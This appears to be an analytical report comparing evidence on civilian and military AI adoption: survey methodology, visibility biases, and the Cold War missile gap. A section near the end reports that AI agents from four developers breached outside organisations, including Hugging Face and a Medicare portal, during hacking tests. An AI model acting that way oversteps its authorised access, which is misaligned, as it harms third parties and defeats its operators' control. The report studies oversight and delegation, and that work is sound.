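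For a controversial use, the analyst may have to start lower in the table. Reporters learned that US forces had used Claude in Venezuela before the public knew the terms that permitted it. People who have used a system must have had access to it, and usually permission too. Evidence of use can therefore fill gaps in the rows above it, but not in the row below, because people can use a system every day and still check all its work.

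The public record on GenAI.mil doesn't show how much users delegate to it. According to Joint Base San Antonio, the site reminds users to double-check its answers, but that doesn't show that they do. An auditor could start with Michael's example of the report to Congress and ask how many of the 5 hours now spent on it go into checking the draft.

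## What civilian adoption surveys measure and where they err

Civilian AI use is much better documented than use of GenAI.mil. Survey organisations publish their questions, sample sizes and often their response rates, so outsiders can work out what a figure measures and where it might be wrong. But in late 2025, three careful American surveys put AI adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%, so an analyst could make civilian adoption look barely begun or nearly complete by choosing among them.

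### The Census Bureau's two questions

The US Census Bureau runs the largest of the three, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses and publishes results every two weeks. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions". A hotel that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

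The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in autumn 2025, as measured by the old survey question. The new question immediately gave about 17%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The share was 19.8% in the two weeks to 3 May 2026 (Digital Watch, *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*) and about 22% by the summer (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026).

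| Period | Question | Share of firms using AI | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | Old | 3.7% to 10% | 6.3 |
| Autumn 2025 | Switch from old to new | 10% to 17% | 7 |
| November 2025 to July 2026 | New | 17% to 22% | 5 |

Joining the two series would show a rise of about 18 points, 7 of which came when the question's wording changed. A little of that 7 may be real growth, because a government shutdown stopped the Census Bureau from collecting data between 1 October and 13 November 2025, according to *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. On the old question, adoption had grown by 3.9 points in the year to September. At that pace, two months would add about 0.7 points, so the new wording probably accounts for more than 6 of the 7.

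An analyst can't correct the old series by multiplying it by 1.7, because the effect of the switch varied by industry. It raised reported adoption by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, according to Allen's (2026) Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Manufacturers apparently used AI more in their offices than on their production lines. A Census economist opposed the switch because it meant losing the Bureau's record of growth since 2023, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Ramp, which sells expense software to businesses, supported the switch.

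The new question does fit firms' use of AI better. In the winter of 2025–26, the Bureau added a longer set of AI questions to the survey. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 52% of businesses using AI used it for sales and marketing, while production was among the least common uses.

But even the broader question may miss many users. The main European survey lists eight kinds of AI and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed applied the European pattern to the 7% of American firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025, and predicted that 34% used it for some purpose. Half that share reported doing so when asked the new Census question. The European ratio may not hold in America, but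 the St. Louis Fed suspects that a list of technologies reminds people of software they would otherwise forget. It points out that the Census Bureau has also found higher rates when it asked more detailed questions.

### Firms, workers and executives

The other two surveys approach different people. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individual workers whether they use generative AI for their job. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks senior executives which of seven kinds of AI their firm uses. Allen compares the results:

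| | Census Bureau | Real-Time Population Survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Someone at the business | Workers | Senior executives |
| Number of responses | About 20,000 per round | 5,000 to 6,000 | 1,032 |
| What counts as AI | Any AI | Generative AI | Seven kinds, including language models and robotics |
| What the percentage describes | Firms that use AI | Workers who use AI | Workers whose firm uses AI |
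| Result for late 2025 | 18% | 41% | 78%, or 54% for language models alone |

Estimates of AI adoption can differ greatly depending on whether they count firms or workers. Suppose a town has nine shops with 10 employees each and a factory with 910. If only the factory uses AI, 10% of the town's firms use it, but 91% of its employees work at a firm that does. American firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers. They also use AI more than smaller firms do. In spring 2026, 37% of them reported using it, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

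Allen thinks the mix of firms in each sample, and whether a survey counts firms or people, explain more of the disagreement than anything else. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting the Census answers by employment raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between it and the executives' figure.

John Haltiwanger, an economist who advises the Bureau on measuring AI, reconciles the Census and executive surveys more fully in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). He and his colleagues found adoption of 50% to 70% in the Census data when they looked only at industries that use AI heavily and gave larger firms more weight. He thinks the executive surveys reach a similar set of firms. If he is right, 78% is about right for those firms but too high for the labour force as a whole. Haltiwanger helped to design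 the Census questions, so he has some stake in their accuracy, but anyone with access to the Bureau's data could repeat his calculation.

The executives' question also has a lower threshold for counting a firm as an AI user. A firm with one machine-learning tool for processing data counts, and so does a firm with robots but no chatbot. Allen adds that businesses may still read the Census question as being about substantial use, because the Bureau originally designed it to measure that.

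If the Census and workers' surveys were both accurate and covered the same people, the share of employees at firms that use AI should be at least as high as the share of workers who use AI for their job, since all of those workers are at places where AI is in use. But the Census data give 32% for the first share, and the workers' survey gives 41% for the second. Haltiwanger found a similar but fairly small gap within the Census survey itself. He suggests that a firm may know that some of its staff write emails with AI but not count this as the firm's own use, because nobody requires it. A business that answers no may therefore mean only that it has not officially adopted AI.

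Measured adoption also depends on how recent and how frequent the use must be. Of all workers in the November 2025 survey, 41% used generative AI for their job, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. In the executives' survey, the most common answer about time spent using AI was up to one hour a week. Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that have adopted AI and the workers' survey for the share of the labour force using generative AI. He treats the 78% as an upper limit on the share of people who have access to AI at work, which is one step below use in the five levels of adoption.

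### McKinsey's survey of companies

Consultants' surveys produce even higher numbers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. In organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

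These are percentages of respondents, not of companies. The 40% is based on 595 people from large organisations, which are rare among businesses. The respondents came from 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted the results by each country's share of world output, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The survey doesn't conflict with the Census Bureau's 18%, because the two describe different populations.

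An organisation also counts as "scaling agents" even if it has moved beyond pilots in only one function. Among individual functions, Tinkoff and colleagues found the highest rate in IT, where 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents. The figure for manufacturing was 3%.

Financial results had not kept up. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed at all to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the year before. The other 63% may still have reported their use accurately, since many people can save an hour a week without it showing in the accounts, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

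Predictions were less reliable. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce over the following year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who took part doesn't explain it. Businesses surveyed by the Census Bureau did better with a simpler prediction. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9% were.

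### Why a respondent might give the wrong answer

Companies sometimes exaggerate their use of AI to impress customers or investors, a practice known as AI washing. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation, which sold drive-through ordering software to fast-food restaurants, had misled investors by claiming that its product removed the need for human order-takers, when people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Three months later, federal prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors in the Philippines were doing it by hand.

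These cases show which way companies are tempted to lie, but not how often they do so in surveys. Investors may pay more for a company that claims to use AI, whereas a business gains nothing by exaggerating on a Census form, which the Bureau must by law keep confidential. Executives may still want to believe that their projects are working. Allen thinks leaders now face pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure, which would push the executives' figures up. He suggests the bias may have run the other way soon after ChatGPT appeared, because companies were worried about security and staff had reason to keep quiet. Such a shift would make adoption appear to grow even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Allen knows of no measurement of either bias.

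In the two legal cases, both companies overstated how much their systems did without people, which is the quantity most relevant to loss of control. A survey that asked about delegation would need to guard against the same exaggeration.

By contrast, employees who use AI without telling their employer lower the figures from firms. Allen cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found a good deal of such use. He doubts that it still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, since so many executives now say that their firms use AI. It may matter more among some groups of workers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, compared what workers and firms reported in 2024. In a few groups, many workers used generative AI although few firms reported adopting AI, which is consistent with employees having started using it on their own.

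*From Exposure to Adoption* more often found that firms reported high adoption while workers reported low use. Slovenian firms adopt AI about as often as German and Austrian ones, but Slovenian workers report using it roughly half as much. This is probably because some AI runs in the background, such as software that screens payments for fraud, and most staff never see it. The workers' survey asked only about generative AI, which would also lower its figures.

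The Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) warns that people can use specialised software without knowing that it contains AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a survey in which only 36% of respondents realised that common consumer products such as navigation apps and voice assistants use AI. This error is a particular problem for studies of delegation, because people easily overlook software that acts without asking anyone. For example, a clerk will remember asking a chatbot for a letter but may never learn that a program rejected ten payments that morning.

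Non-response is the hardest error to assess, because its direction is unknown. Around 10% of the businesses that the Census Bureau approached answered its longer set of AI questions, giving about 117,000 replies. In a simple random sample of that size, chance would shift an estimate of 18% by only about 0.2 points either way. But if 12% of the businesses that didn't reply were using AI, the true share would be 12.6%, and if 25% were, it would be 24.3%. The Bureau can adjust for differences it knows about, such as size and industry, but not for any tendency for AI enthusiasts to answer or for busy, heavily automated firms to ignore the form. About 10% to 11% of those who answered the regular AI question in late 2025 also said they did not know whether their business used AI.

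### Checking answers against logs

Researchers can test self-reports by comparing them with records of what people did. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) did this with students' ChatGPT conversations. The students' accounts mostly matched the logs, but only 17% said they used AI for drafting and 14% for editing, and the logs showed both more often. Some students may have been reluctant to admit that AI had written part of their work, or may have forgotten small requests. The researchers used a language model to sort the conversations, so the figures from the logs may also contain mistakes.

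If workers behave like these students, surveys are more accurate about whether people use AI than about what they use it for. That is a large assumption, because an employee whose boss has told everyone to use AI has different reasons to misreport than a student who fears an accusation of cheating.

Logs also have gaps. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) measured adoption by tracking visits to ChatGPT's website from home computers, which misses people who use the phone app or another company's chatbot. The researchers therefore kept counting a household as an adopter after its visits stopped, because it might have switched to something they couldn't track. AI companies have fuller records, including how long agents work without interruption, but each company has them only for its own customers.

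### More code, few more releases

Even accurate usage figures may be a poor measure of how much difference AI makes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combined their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool, then compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

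The study covers three generations of coding tools. The first suggests code as a developer types, the second writes and edits code alongside the developer, and the third works alone on a task until it is finished. The table shows how much activity rose after developers had adopted all three. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes before they become part of a project.

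| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app stores and found that new apps had become more common. Judging by ratings and downloads in each app's first three months, however, people did not spend more time on new apps overall.

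Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do. If an agent writes five times as much code but the same two people have to review it, their reviewing speed limits total output. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. With an elasticity that low, more code soon stops helping unless people also do more work. AI could keep raising output without extra human work if the elasticity were 1 or more.

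The study is observational, so developers chose when to adopt the tools, and someone about to start a big project may be more likely to try one. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their earlier activity and ran the same test on coding tools without AI, which reduces this possible bias but can't remove it. They also had little data on private code and none on software that companies write for their own use. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a different method and found a similar contrast. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new functions in the Python programming language in the United States, but that this raised developers' output by 3.6%.

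The gap between code and releases is also relevant to delegation. If human review is holding releases back, then people are still reviewing, at least in public projects. If releases start to catch up with commits, teams may have stopped checking. But the gap would also narrow if reviewers got faster or if better tools needed less checking, so a narrower gap would be only weak evidence that people had given up control.

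### The missing question about delegation

None of the adoption figures measures how often AI output takes effect before anyone checks it. The closest measure is a question in the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) about whether AI performed "a task previously done by an employee" and, if so, whether the number of such tasks was small, moderate or large. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI used it only to support tasks that employees still did. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced a small number. Haltiwanger adds that only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI.

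Replacing an employee's task isn't the same as delegating it, so these answers are weak evidence that businesses have handed over little work. If an insurer's software writes every refusal letter but a manager reads each one before it goes out, the insurer has replaced a clerk's task without delegating it. If the same insurer lets software flag customers for higher premiums every night, which no employee ever did, it has delegated a task but would probably report it as a new one. The number of tasks is also a poor measure of their importance, since a single one could be deciding who gets a loan.

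McKinsey asks about human checks only indirectly. Its survey defines agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps", but an agent can fit that definition and still wait for human approval before the last step. McKinsey also asks whether the organisation has determined "how and when model outputs need a human in the loop", but a company that had decided its outputs never need one could answer yes.

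In May 2025, one survey did ask 1,503 American adults whether they check what generative AI produces (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). About 75% of those who answered the question said they do so at least some of the time. That answer could come from someone who verifies every figure or someone who verified one last month. It also combines work and private use, and respondents may have overstated how careful they are. Kelley and colleagues note that there is very little other research on how people check AI output in everyday life.

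It would be better to ask the insurer which claims its software pays or refuses before anyone reads the file, and what share of all claims these make up. Managers may not know that staff approve recommendations unread, so the survey could also ask how many recommendations staff changed in the past month, which the insurer could look up. In September 2026 the Census Bureau invited comments on new AI questions for its regular survey. According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), the three it proposes to add cover the use of generative AI and its effects on total employment and on new employees.

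## How unequal visibility distorts the comparison

The US Census Bureau can survey businesses about AI, but nobody can survey the world's armies in the same way. This difference can introduce two biases, both long recognised by researchers in other fields, into comparisons of civilian and military AI.

### Streetlights and bright stars

Streetlight bias is the error of looking where evidence is easy to find and treating the result as the whole picture. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Searching where evidence is easy to find can be sensible, since a search elsewhere may find nothing. The mistake is to draw conclusions about places that weren't searched. A researcher makes this mistake by counting AI deployments in company surveys and agency inventories and concluding that AI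 is mostly a civilian technology.

Malmquist bias, which the Swedish astronomer Gunnar Malmquist described in 1922, affects what people notice in the places where they do look. A survey of the sky records only stars that look brighter than some limit, and a star's light weakens with the square of its distance. A star that gives off 100 times as much light as another is therefore visible from 10 times as far away, so the survey covers 1,000 times as much space for stars of that kind. If the dim stars were 1,000 times as common, the survey would still record equal numbers of both, and an astronomer who didn't correct for this would conclude that half of all stars are bright.

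Some military AI systems are also much easier to notice than others. Software that helps to kill people attracts far more whistleblowers and reporters than software that orders tyres. In the earlier example, an army had 10 targeting systems, each with a 30% chance of leaking, and 90 other systems, each with a 1% chance, so the public heard of about three targeting systems and one other.

Astronomers can correct for the bias by giving less weight to stars they could have seen from far away. An analyst could likewise divide the number of known systems of each kind by the chance that a system of that kind leaks. Dividing the three known targeting systems by 0.3 gives 10, and dividing the average of 0.9 known ordinary systems by 0.01 gives 90, which are the true totals. But the correction is accurate only on average. There is a 40% chance that none of the 90 ordinary systems leaks, which would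 make the estimate zero, and if two leak the estimate is 200. Astronomers also know how faint a star their telescopes can detect, whereas nobody has measured how often military AI systems leak.

In astronomy, Malmquist bias can create false trends. Only very luminous stars are visible at great distances, so distant stars seem more luminous on average than nearby ones. A similar bias could affect comparisons of armies. If only the most dramatic AI systems of a very secretive state become public, its known systems will look more dangerous on average than those of a more open state, even if both use AI in the same way.

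### Two sectors with 100 deployments each

Suppose that civilian organisations and the military each have 100 real AI deployments. The public civilian record contains 90 entries, of which 80 are real and 10 are false, perhaps because companies described pilots as finished products. The public military record contains 30, of which 20 are real and 10 are false. An analyst who counts entries will conclude that civilian deployments outnumber military ones by 3 to 1, even though the true totals are equal.

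Correcting only one of the two errors doesn't necessarily help:

| Correction | Civilian | Military | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 30 | 3 to 1 |
| Remove the false entries | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 |
| Allow for unrecorded deployments | 112.5 | 150 | 3 to 4 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 |

Readers who discount exaggerated claims but don't allow for secrecy end up further from the truth than if they had corrected for neither. If they allow for secrecy but believe every claim, they conclude that the military is ahead.

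The table assumes that the analyst knows the recorded share, meaning the fraction of real deployments that leave a public trace, and the number of false entries. In practice she has to guess both. She can then estimate the total with a simple formula:

real deployments = (entries − false entries) ÷ recorded share

Suppose she thinks that the civilian recorded share is between 0.7 and 0.9 and that 5 to 15 of the entries are false. The civilian total could then be anywhere from 75 ÷ 0.9, or about 83, to 85 ÷ 0.7, or about 121. For the military, she thinks the share could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, with 0 to 15 false entries, so the total could be anywhere from 15 ÷ 0.5, or 30, to 30 ÷ 0.1, or 300. Civilian deployments could outnumber military ones by about 4 to 1, or be outnumbered by more than 3 to 1, so she cannot tell from the data which sector has more.

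Most of the uncertainty comes from the military recorded share. If she knew that exactly 10 military entries were false, the total could still be anywhere from 40 to 200. If she knew instead that the share was exactly 0.2, the range would shrink to between 75 and 150.

However, she doesn't need to know the exact share to rank the sectors. Whatever the number of false entries within her range, civilian deployments are more numerous if the share is above about 36%, and military deployments are more numerous if it is below about 12%. To estimate the share, she could take systems that were revealed independently, such as those on a declassified list, and check how many had already left a public trace. If 2 out of 25 had, her best estimate would be 8%, but sampling error would leave a range of about 1% to 26%. That would rule out a share above 36% without proving that military deployments are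 more numerous. The estimate would also require the listed systems to be fairly typical, but officials tend to declassify old or harmless ones first.

Unequal visibility can distort trends as well as totals. If reporters began to investigate military AI more thoroughly, the military record could double from 30 entries to 60 without any new deployments. NASA's change in reporting had a similar effect on the civilian inventory.

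### Stefanick and Sullivan on the pace of military AI

Two writers on military AI have made opposite errors of this kind. Tom Stefanick, a specialist in naval and surveillance technology, argued in Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn't swept the military* that the US armed forces used AI far less than online businesses did. The article is probably from 2018 or later, because his previous career in scientific consulting ended that year, according to his Brookings biography. It also seems to predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, since it discusses image recognition and game-playing programs but not language models.

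Stefanick asked whether more advanced AI was "secretly flourishing" in the military behind classification, and answered no for two reasons. Defense Department programmes regularly publicise unclassified successes to recruit staff, attract private investment and justify their funding. Congressional budget oversight also requires most programmes to give some description of their purpose and progress.

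Both are reasons to think that enough deployments are recorded for a missing record to be evidence that there was no deployment. The first is plausible for systems that officials are proud of and free to discuss, but it doesn't apply to uses they would rather hide from an enemy or the public. The second is weaker because a budget document can describe a radar's purpose and progress without mentioning the AI inside it.

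Events in 2026 provide a partial test. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Other accounts credit Maven as a whole, so Claude's part is less certain than that wording suggests. The Pentagon had publicised Maven, as Stefanick would have predicted. But outsiders learned about officers' use of Claude in the war from anonymous sources in newspapers, not from success stories or budget documents.

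Stefanick also made an argument that doesn't depend on what the Pentagon publishes. The AI of his time needed huge amounts of accurately labelled data. Internet users supply such data for free when they caption photographs or click on advertisements, whereas an enemy hides its signals or sends false ones. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues more broadly that commercial AI succeeds in favourable institutional conditions that war may not provide.

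Language models weaken this argument for some tasks. Developers train them largely on text unrelated to any particular enemy, so an army can buy a model that already summarises reports well. The argument still holds for tasks like recognising a new enemy radar. Stefanick may therefore have been right about the military of his day because it lacked data, even though his reasons for dismissing secret progress were weak.

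Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at West Point, the US Army's academy, wrote *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* in response to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They think AI will spread gradually, like electricity, though they make an exception for the military. Sullivan writes that AI may be moving slowly through civilian institutions, but on the battlefield "it's in a full sprint". He attributes the difference to competition between states, the military's ability to make others bear the consequences of failure, and the secrecy that protects military systems from outside criticism.

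Sullivan also calls the performance of AI systems "unknown and hotly debated", but only when discussing Israel's Lavender and Gospel. His claims are consistent, because an army can quickly adopt a system whose accuracy outsiders don't know. But the secrecy he describes also conceals how many units use a system and how often, which outsiders would need to know to measure the pace of adoption.

Much of his evidence for rapid adoption is about intentions. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy tells staff that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It also orders a review of funding for exercises that make too little use of AI. This is good evidence of what the Pentagon's leaders want, but units may not have followed the instructions, and Steckler found little change in how they fight. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*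 describes a department caught in a "scaling trap", in which impressive pilot projects fail to spread.

His other evidence comes largely from the wars in Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and Iran, where military AI is most visible. He reports that Lavender and the Gospel helped Israel increase the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. That is a 730-fold increase, but an army at war looks for more targets with or without AI. His main civilian example is health care, which he chose because doctors are cautious, and he doesn't discuss software companies, where AI coding tools have spread quickly. He also writes that the Pentagon has deployed advanced AI tools to "millions of personnel". That fits the number of people with access to GenAI.mil, but not the number who had used it by then.

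Sullivan may still be right about targeting in wartime. His examples show that some armies adopted some systems very quickly, but they can't show how quickly militaries adopt AI on average, or that they adopt it faster than civilians do.

### The missile gap of 1957–61

In the late 1950s, American officials had to compare their own weapons with Soviet weapons that they could barely observe. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter (1975) recall in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, that the agency's analysts accepted this claim as fact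 in a paper that June.

The table compares the US intelligence agencies' main estimates with the numbers that analysts later established:

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Estimate approved in February 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 50–100 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 100–200 | | 38 |
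| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The first estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. It was a forecast, and part of the error came from a wrong guess about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, so American analysts expected it to deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was hard to handle and could not stay fueled for long, and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile. In June 1961, the agencies were estimating the current number of launchers, not forecasting it, and their estimate was still at least 12 times the true figure.

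In June 1961 the Air Force thought that the Soviet Union had at least 120 launchers, while the Army and Navy correctly thought it had "a few". *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA volume for the controversy's 50th anniversary, points out that the worst exaggerations came from the service that stood to gain most from them. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so a low estimate may have suited them too.

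Much of the dispute was about what to infer from a lack of evidence. In early 1960 a committee reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the Soviet test range. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the others. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on the problem, accepted that American spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, which could explain why nobody had seen other launch sites. But they calculated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories to build, and gaps in the photographs could not explain why there was no sign of these. The lack of evidence was therefore a good reason to doubt that the Soviets had a large force, but not a small one.

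Their argument is a better version of Stefanick's, because they worked out which signs a large programme could not avoid leaving. It is harder to apply to AI, because a contractor can give another command access to targeting software without any construction. If AI had transformed an entire army, outsiders should notice some signs, such as new training courses and large orders for computing capacity. But a few hundred officers could start accepting the software's suggestions unread without outsiders noticing.

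American analysts could detect flight tests fairly reliably, so they learned more from an absence of tests. A panel of experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By August there had been only 15, and the panel concluded, correctly, that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme.

In June 1961 the agencies admitted that they could not tell whether they had so little evidence of launch sites because poor coverage and good Soviet security had hidden them or because the deployment was small, according to Parkinson and Potter. New sources soon settled the question. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, had produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights,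 according to Bird and Bird. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, as they reported in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). With that coverage, finding nothing in those areas was evidence that the deployment was small, and the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still estimated about 50.

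The September estimate also shows that the agencies had misjudged where the missiles were. Many of the suspected areas contained no ICBM sites, and two of the five confirmed or possible sites were in places nobody had suspected.

Secrecy doesn't always lead to overestimates. The agencies had estimated that there were roughly 250 to 300 launchers for the medium-range missiles that threatened Europe, and the new evidence supported that figure. They even raised their estimate of how many of these missiles Soviet planners wanted. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, came closer on ICBMs but did worse on medium-range missiles. Secrecy left a wide range of possible estimates, and analysts chose among them according to their assumptions and interests. For ICBMs, Khrushchev's boasts and American fear both favoured a high number. Officials who boast about their own military AI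 and warn about their rivals' could have a similar effect today.

The error about ICBMs mattered because people acted on it. CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) blames the error partly on public comparisons between estimated Soviet missile programmes and planned American ones. After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking distant targets, and by 1961 at the latest it had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union. If analysts overestimate a rival's military AI in the same way, they could help start an arms race.

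### Agents that broke into outside systems

The same problem affects reports of AI systems acting outside their operators' control. In 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had breached computer systems belonging to others.

The best-documented breach was at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, when the company's agents were being tested on their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

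On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google also disclosed breaches by their agents. The four companies' agents breached outside systems including an Australian Medicare portal.

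No comparable public reports have come from classified networks, but their absence gives little support to the view that military AI is under better control, or to the view that the military is hiding its accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent has caused a serious incident on a given classified network. If such an incident would have a 5% chance of becoming public, and there is a 1% chance of a false report without one, hearing nothing lowers her estimate only to about 29%. If a developer's incidents had an 80% chance of becoming public, hearing nothing would lower a 30% estimate for the developer to about 8%.

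A large difference of this kind is plausible because of who is likely to notice a breach. Hugging Face is an independent company that could detect an intrusion and announce it without asking OpenAI. The victim of an incident on a classified network would probably be another part of the same government and bound by the same secrecy rules. If a military agent attacked a foreign system without authorisation, the foreign government might well assume that someone had ordered the attack. The model's developer might not know what had happened either. Anthropic, for example, cannot see how the military uses Claude Gov.

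There may also have been fewer incidents to report, since an agent on a network with no internet connection can reach fewer outside systems. Developers deliberately test their agents' hacking ability, sometimes with more than a thousand agents at once, while outsiders don't know how many agents run on classified networks or what they are allowed to do. Without that number, even a reliable report of zero incidents could mean that the controls worked or that hardly any agents were running. An incident count published by an inspector who had searched the logs, together with the number of agents in use, would be much stronger evidence than an absence of reports.

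The developers' own record is incomplete too. Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after the earliest of its tests. Malmquist bias probably affects which cases become public, because a breach of a well-known company or a government portal is easier to notice than an agent that exceeds its permissions on its developer's computers. The known cases therefore probably overstate the proportion of incidents that harm outsiders and understate how often agents exceed their permissions.

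These incidents also arose in a setting that neither pathway covers. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, not doing a job that people had handed over to them, and the developers were not states deploying weapons out of fear of a rival. If an analyst counted the four companies' disclosures as evidence for civilian delegation, since the companies are private, that pathway would look more advanced mainly because AI developers are easier to observe than armies. The analyst should count incidents at developers separately and check whether a business or an army is already using similar agents with similar access in each case.

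## Indicators that both pathways predict

Most of the facts people cite as evidence are likely under either pathway, so even complete records of military AI would not settle the comparison. For example, companies build bigger data centres whether their customers are insurers or armies.

An analyst can test an indicator by estimating how probable it would be in each of two imagined worlds. In the arms-race world, armies rush to deploy AI because they fear rivals, while firms and public services mostly keep people in charge of decisions. In the delegation world, firms and public services hand more and more decisions to AI, while armies are cautious. The probabilities below are rough judgements, and readers can substitute their own.

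| Indicator | Arms-race world | Delegation world | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising capability and longer autonomous tasks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | Does not discriminate |
| Growing data-centre spending | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Does not discriminate |
| Growing AI company revenue | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 | Barely favours delegation |
| Chip export controls | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Weakly favours the arms race |
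| "Race with China" rhetoric | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | Weakly favours the arms race |
| Weakened company safety commitments | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Does not discriminate |
| Government contracts with AI companies | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | Barely favours the arms race |
| General-purpose chatbots for defence staff | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Barely favours the arms race |

The highest ratio, 1.5 for export controls, would raise a probability of 50% only to 60%.

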